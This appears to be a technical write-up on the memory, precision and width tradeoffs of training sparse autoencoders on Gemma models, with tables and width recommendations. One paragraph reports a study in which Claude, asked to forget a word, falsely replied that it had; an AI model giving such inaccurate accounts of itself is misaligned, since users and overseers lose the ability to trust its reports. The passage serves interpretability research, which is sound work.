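Memory often limits width before compute does. A sparse autoencoder with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B has 4.8 billion parameters. In ordinary 32-bit training, each parameter needs 16 bytes: four for its value, four for its gradient and eight for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. The total is 72 of the about 79 gibibytes usable on an H100, not counting the latents' values on each batch.

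*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, fits a million-latent dictionary onto one H100 in two ways. One is low precision, which stores the parameters in 16 bits and the running averages in 8. The other is recomputation, which processes the dictionary in blocks and recalculates intermediate values when needed instead of keeping them all in memory.

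| Latents | Method | Peak memory | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | Full precision | 49.6 GiB | 0.18 |
| 262,144 | Low precision | 22.5 GiB | 0.13 |
| 524,288 | Low precision | 44.6 GiB | 0.26 |
| 524,288 | Low precision and recomputation | 22.9 GiB | 0.35 |
| 1,048,576 | Full precision and recomputation | Does not fit | |
| 1,048,576 | Low precision and recomputation | 45.5 GiB | 0.80 |

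Low precision saves memory and time, while recomputation saves memory but slows training. With Gemma running on the same GPU, a step of 4,096 tokens took 0.78 seconds at a million latents. At that speed, 16 billion tokens would take about 850 hours, or five weeks, and cost roughly $2,100 if an H100 costs $2.50 an hour. The run lasted only 200 steps, so it showed that training fits on one GPU but didn't test whether the resulting dictionary is any good.

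The quality tests used SAEs with up to 524,288 latents. On 113 probing tasks, 8-bit running averages lowered the AUC by 0.003 or less, which is within the noise between repeated runs. But on the tokens that begin a sequence, reconstruction error was 23 times higher than with full precision. These tokens have unusually large activations, and the SAEs hadn't trained on them.

Stochastic rounding reduced that to about twice as high. It rounds up or down at random, so a value of 0.1 becomes 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. This preserves small updates on average instead of always losing them, and it takes no extra memory and only about 1.6% more time. JumpReLU SAEs also need a precaution for their thresholds, because 8-bit averages there left about four times as many latents active as full precision did. Keeping full precision for the thresholds alone largely prevented this in a short test.

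The same experiments give a reason to doubt that the extra width is worthwhile. Across 12 low-precision dictionaries with 32,768 to 524,288 latents, probing AUC stayed between 0.775 and 0.792, while a probe on the raw activations reached 0.926. Each run used fewer than a billion tokens, so the widest dictionaries may have needed more training.

Wider dictionaries also had higher error on the unusual tokens. Even in full precision, going from 32,768 to 131,072 latents raised the error on those tokens from about 3 times to 17 times the error on ordinary ones. Average error doesn't show this, so a dictionary meant for monitoring strange inputs needs to be tested on them.

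### Spreading the cost over a million directions

Templeton and colleagues argue that one training run "amortizes" the work of finding directions. Probing requires a separate set of examples for each concept, but a dictionary supplies millions of directions at once, and finding a relevant one usually takes one or a few prompts. A million-latent dictionary on Gemma 2 2B would take about three seconds of GPU time per latent, by the estimate above.

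That figure understates the time spent per useful latent, because it counts latents nobody will look at. If a project uses 50 of them, each one took 17 hours. Taking a difference in means for 50 concepts needs very little compute, although someone has to write the examples. The training time is therefore easiest to justify for dictionaries that many people share, such as Gemma Scope, and hard to justify for a team that trains its own to answer one question.

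A dictionary can also help researchers find a latent they hadn't thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it replied that it had, though forgetting is impossible for this kind of model. Among the latents active just before the reply was one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they increased its activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. They say they might not have predicted that such a latent would matter.

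They also built directions from the same few examples they had used to find certain latents. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them most, and most failed to steer the model as expected, even where the latents worked. Latents therefore have an advantage when examples are scarce, but it probably shrinks when there are more, since difference-in-means beat SAEs on AxBench with 144 labelled examples per concept.

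### Which width for which job

Even a free dictionary takes compute and memory to use. The table gives rough figures for Gemma 2 9B, which itself takes up about 18 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The second column compares the encoder's compute with that of one pass through the whole model.

| Latents | Extra compute per token, one layer | Memory, one layer | Memory, all 42 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
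| 16,384 | 0.6% | 0.2 GB | 10 GB |
| 262,144 | 10% | 3.8 GB | 158 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 41% | 15 GB | 631 GB |

These figures fit Google DeepMind's advice to use 262,000 latents for most purposes and to consider 16,000 for circuit analysis. Circuit analysis needs dictionaries from many layers at once, and the number of possible connections between two layers grows with the square of the width. At 16,000 latents, the whole set of dictionaries fits on one GPU alongside the model.

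The evidence on probing, steering and coverage supports these choices:

| Job | Sensible width |
|---|---|
| Detecting a known concept with labelled examples | No SAE; use a linear probe on the raw activations |
| Testing a new SAE training method | 16,000, then one wider run to check that the result holds |
| Tracing circuits through many layers | 16,000 |
| Exploring what a model represents, or looking for latents to steer with | 262,000, if someone has already trained it |
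| Finding concepts rarer than about once per 262,000 tokens | 1 million or more, at one well-chosen layer |

The main reason to use a 262,000-latent dictionary for steering is that it offers more latents to choose from, since nobody has shown that wider dictionaries contain better directions. Someone who mainly wants lower delta loss should try fine-tuning on KL divergence before adding latents.

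The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that the number of live latents determines how rare a concept the dictionary can cover. Going from 262,000 latents to a million extends coverage only to concepts four times rarer, and takes about ten times the compute if training runs to convergence.

For a specialised subject, training a narrow dictionary on specialised text may be a better choice. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens of general text might appear once in 10,000 tokens of virology papers, which would be often enough for a dictionary with 16,000 latents to learn it. This works only if frequency in the SAE's training data is what matters, which Templeton and colleagues couldn't establish. But a narrow dictionary takes so little compute to train that it makes sense to try it first.
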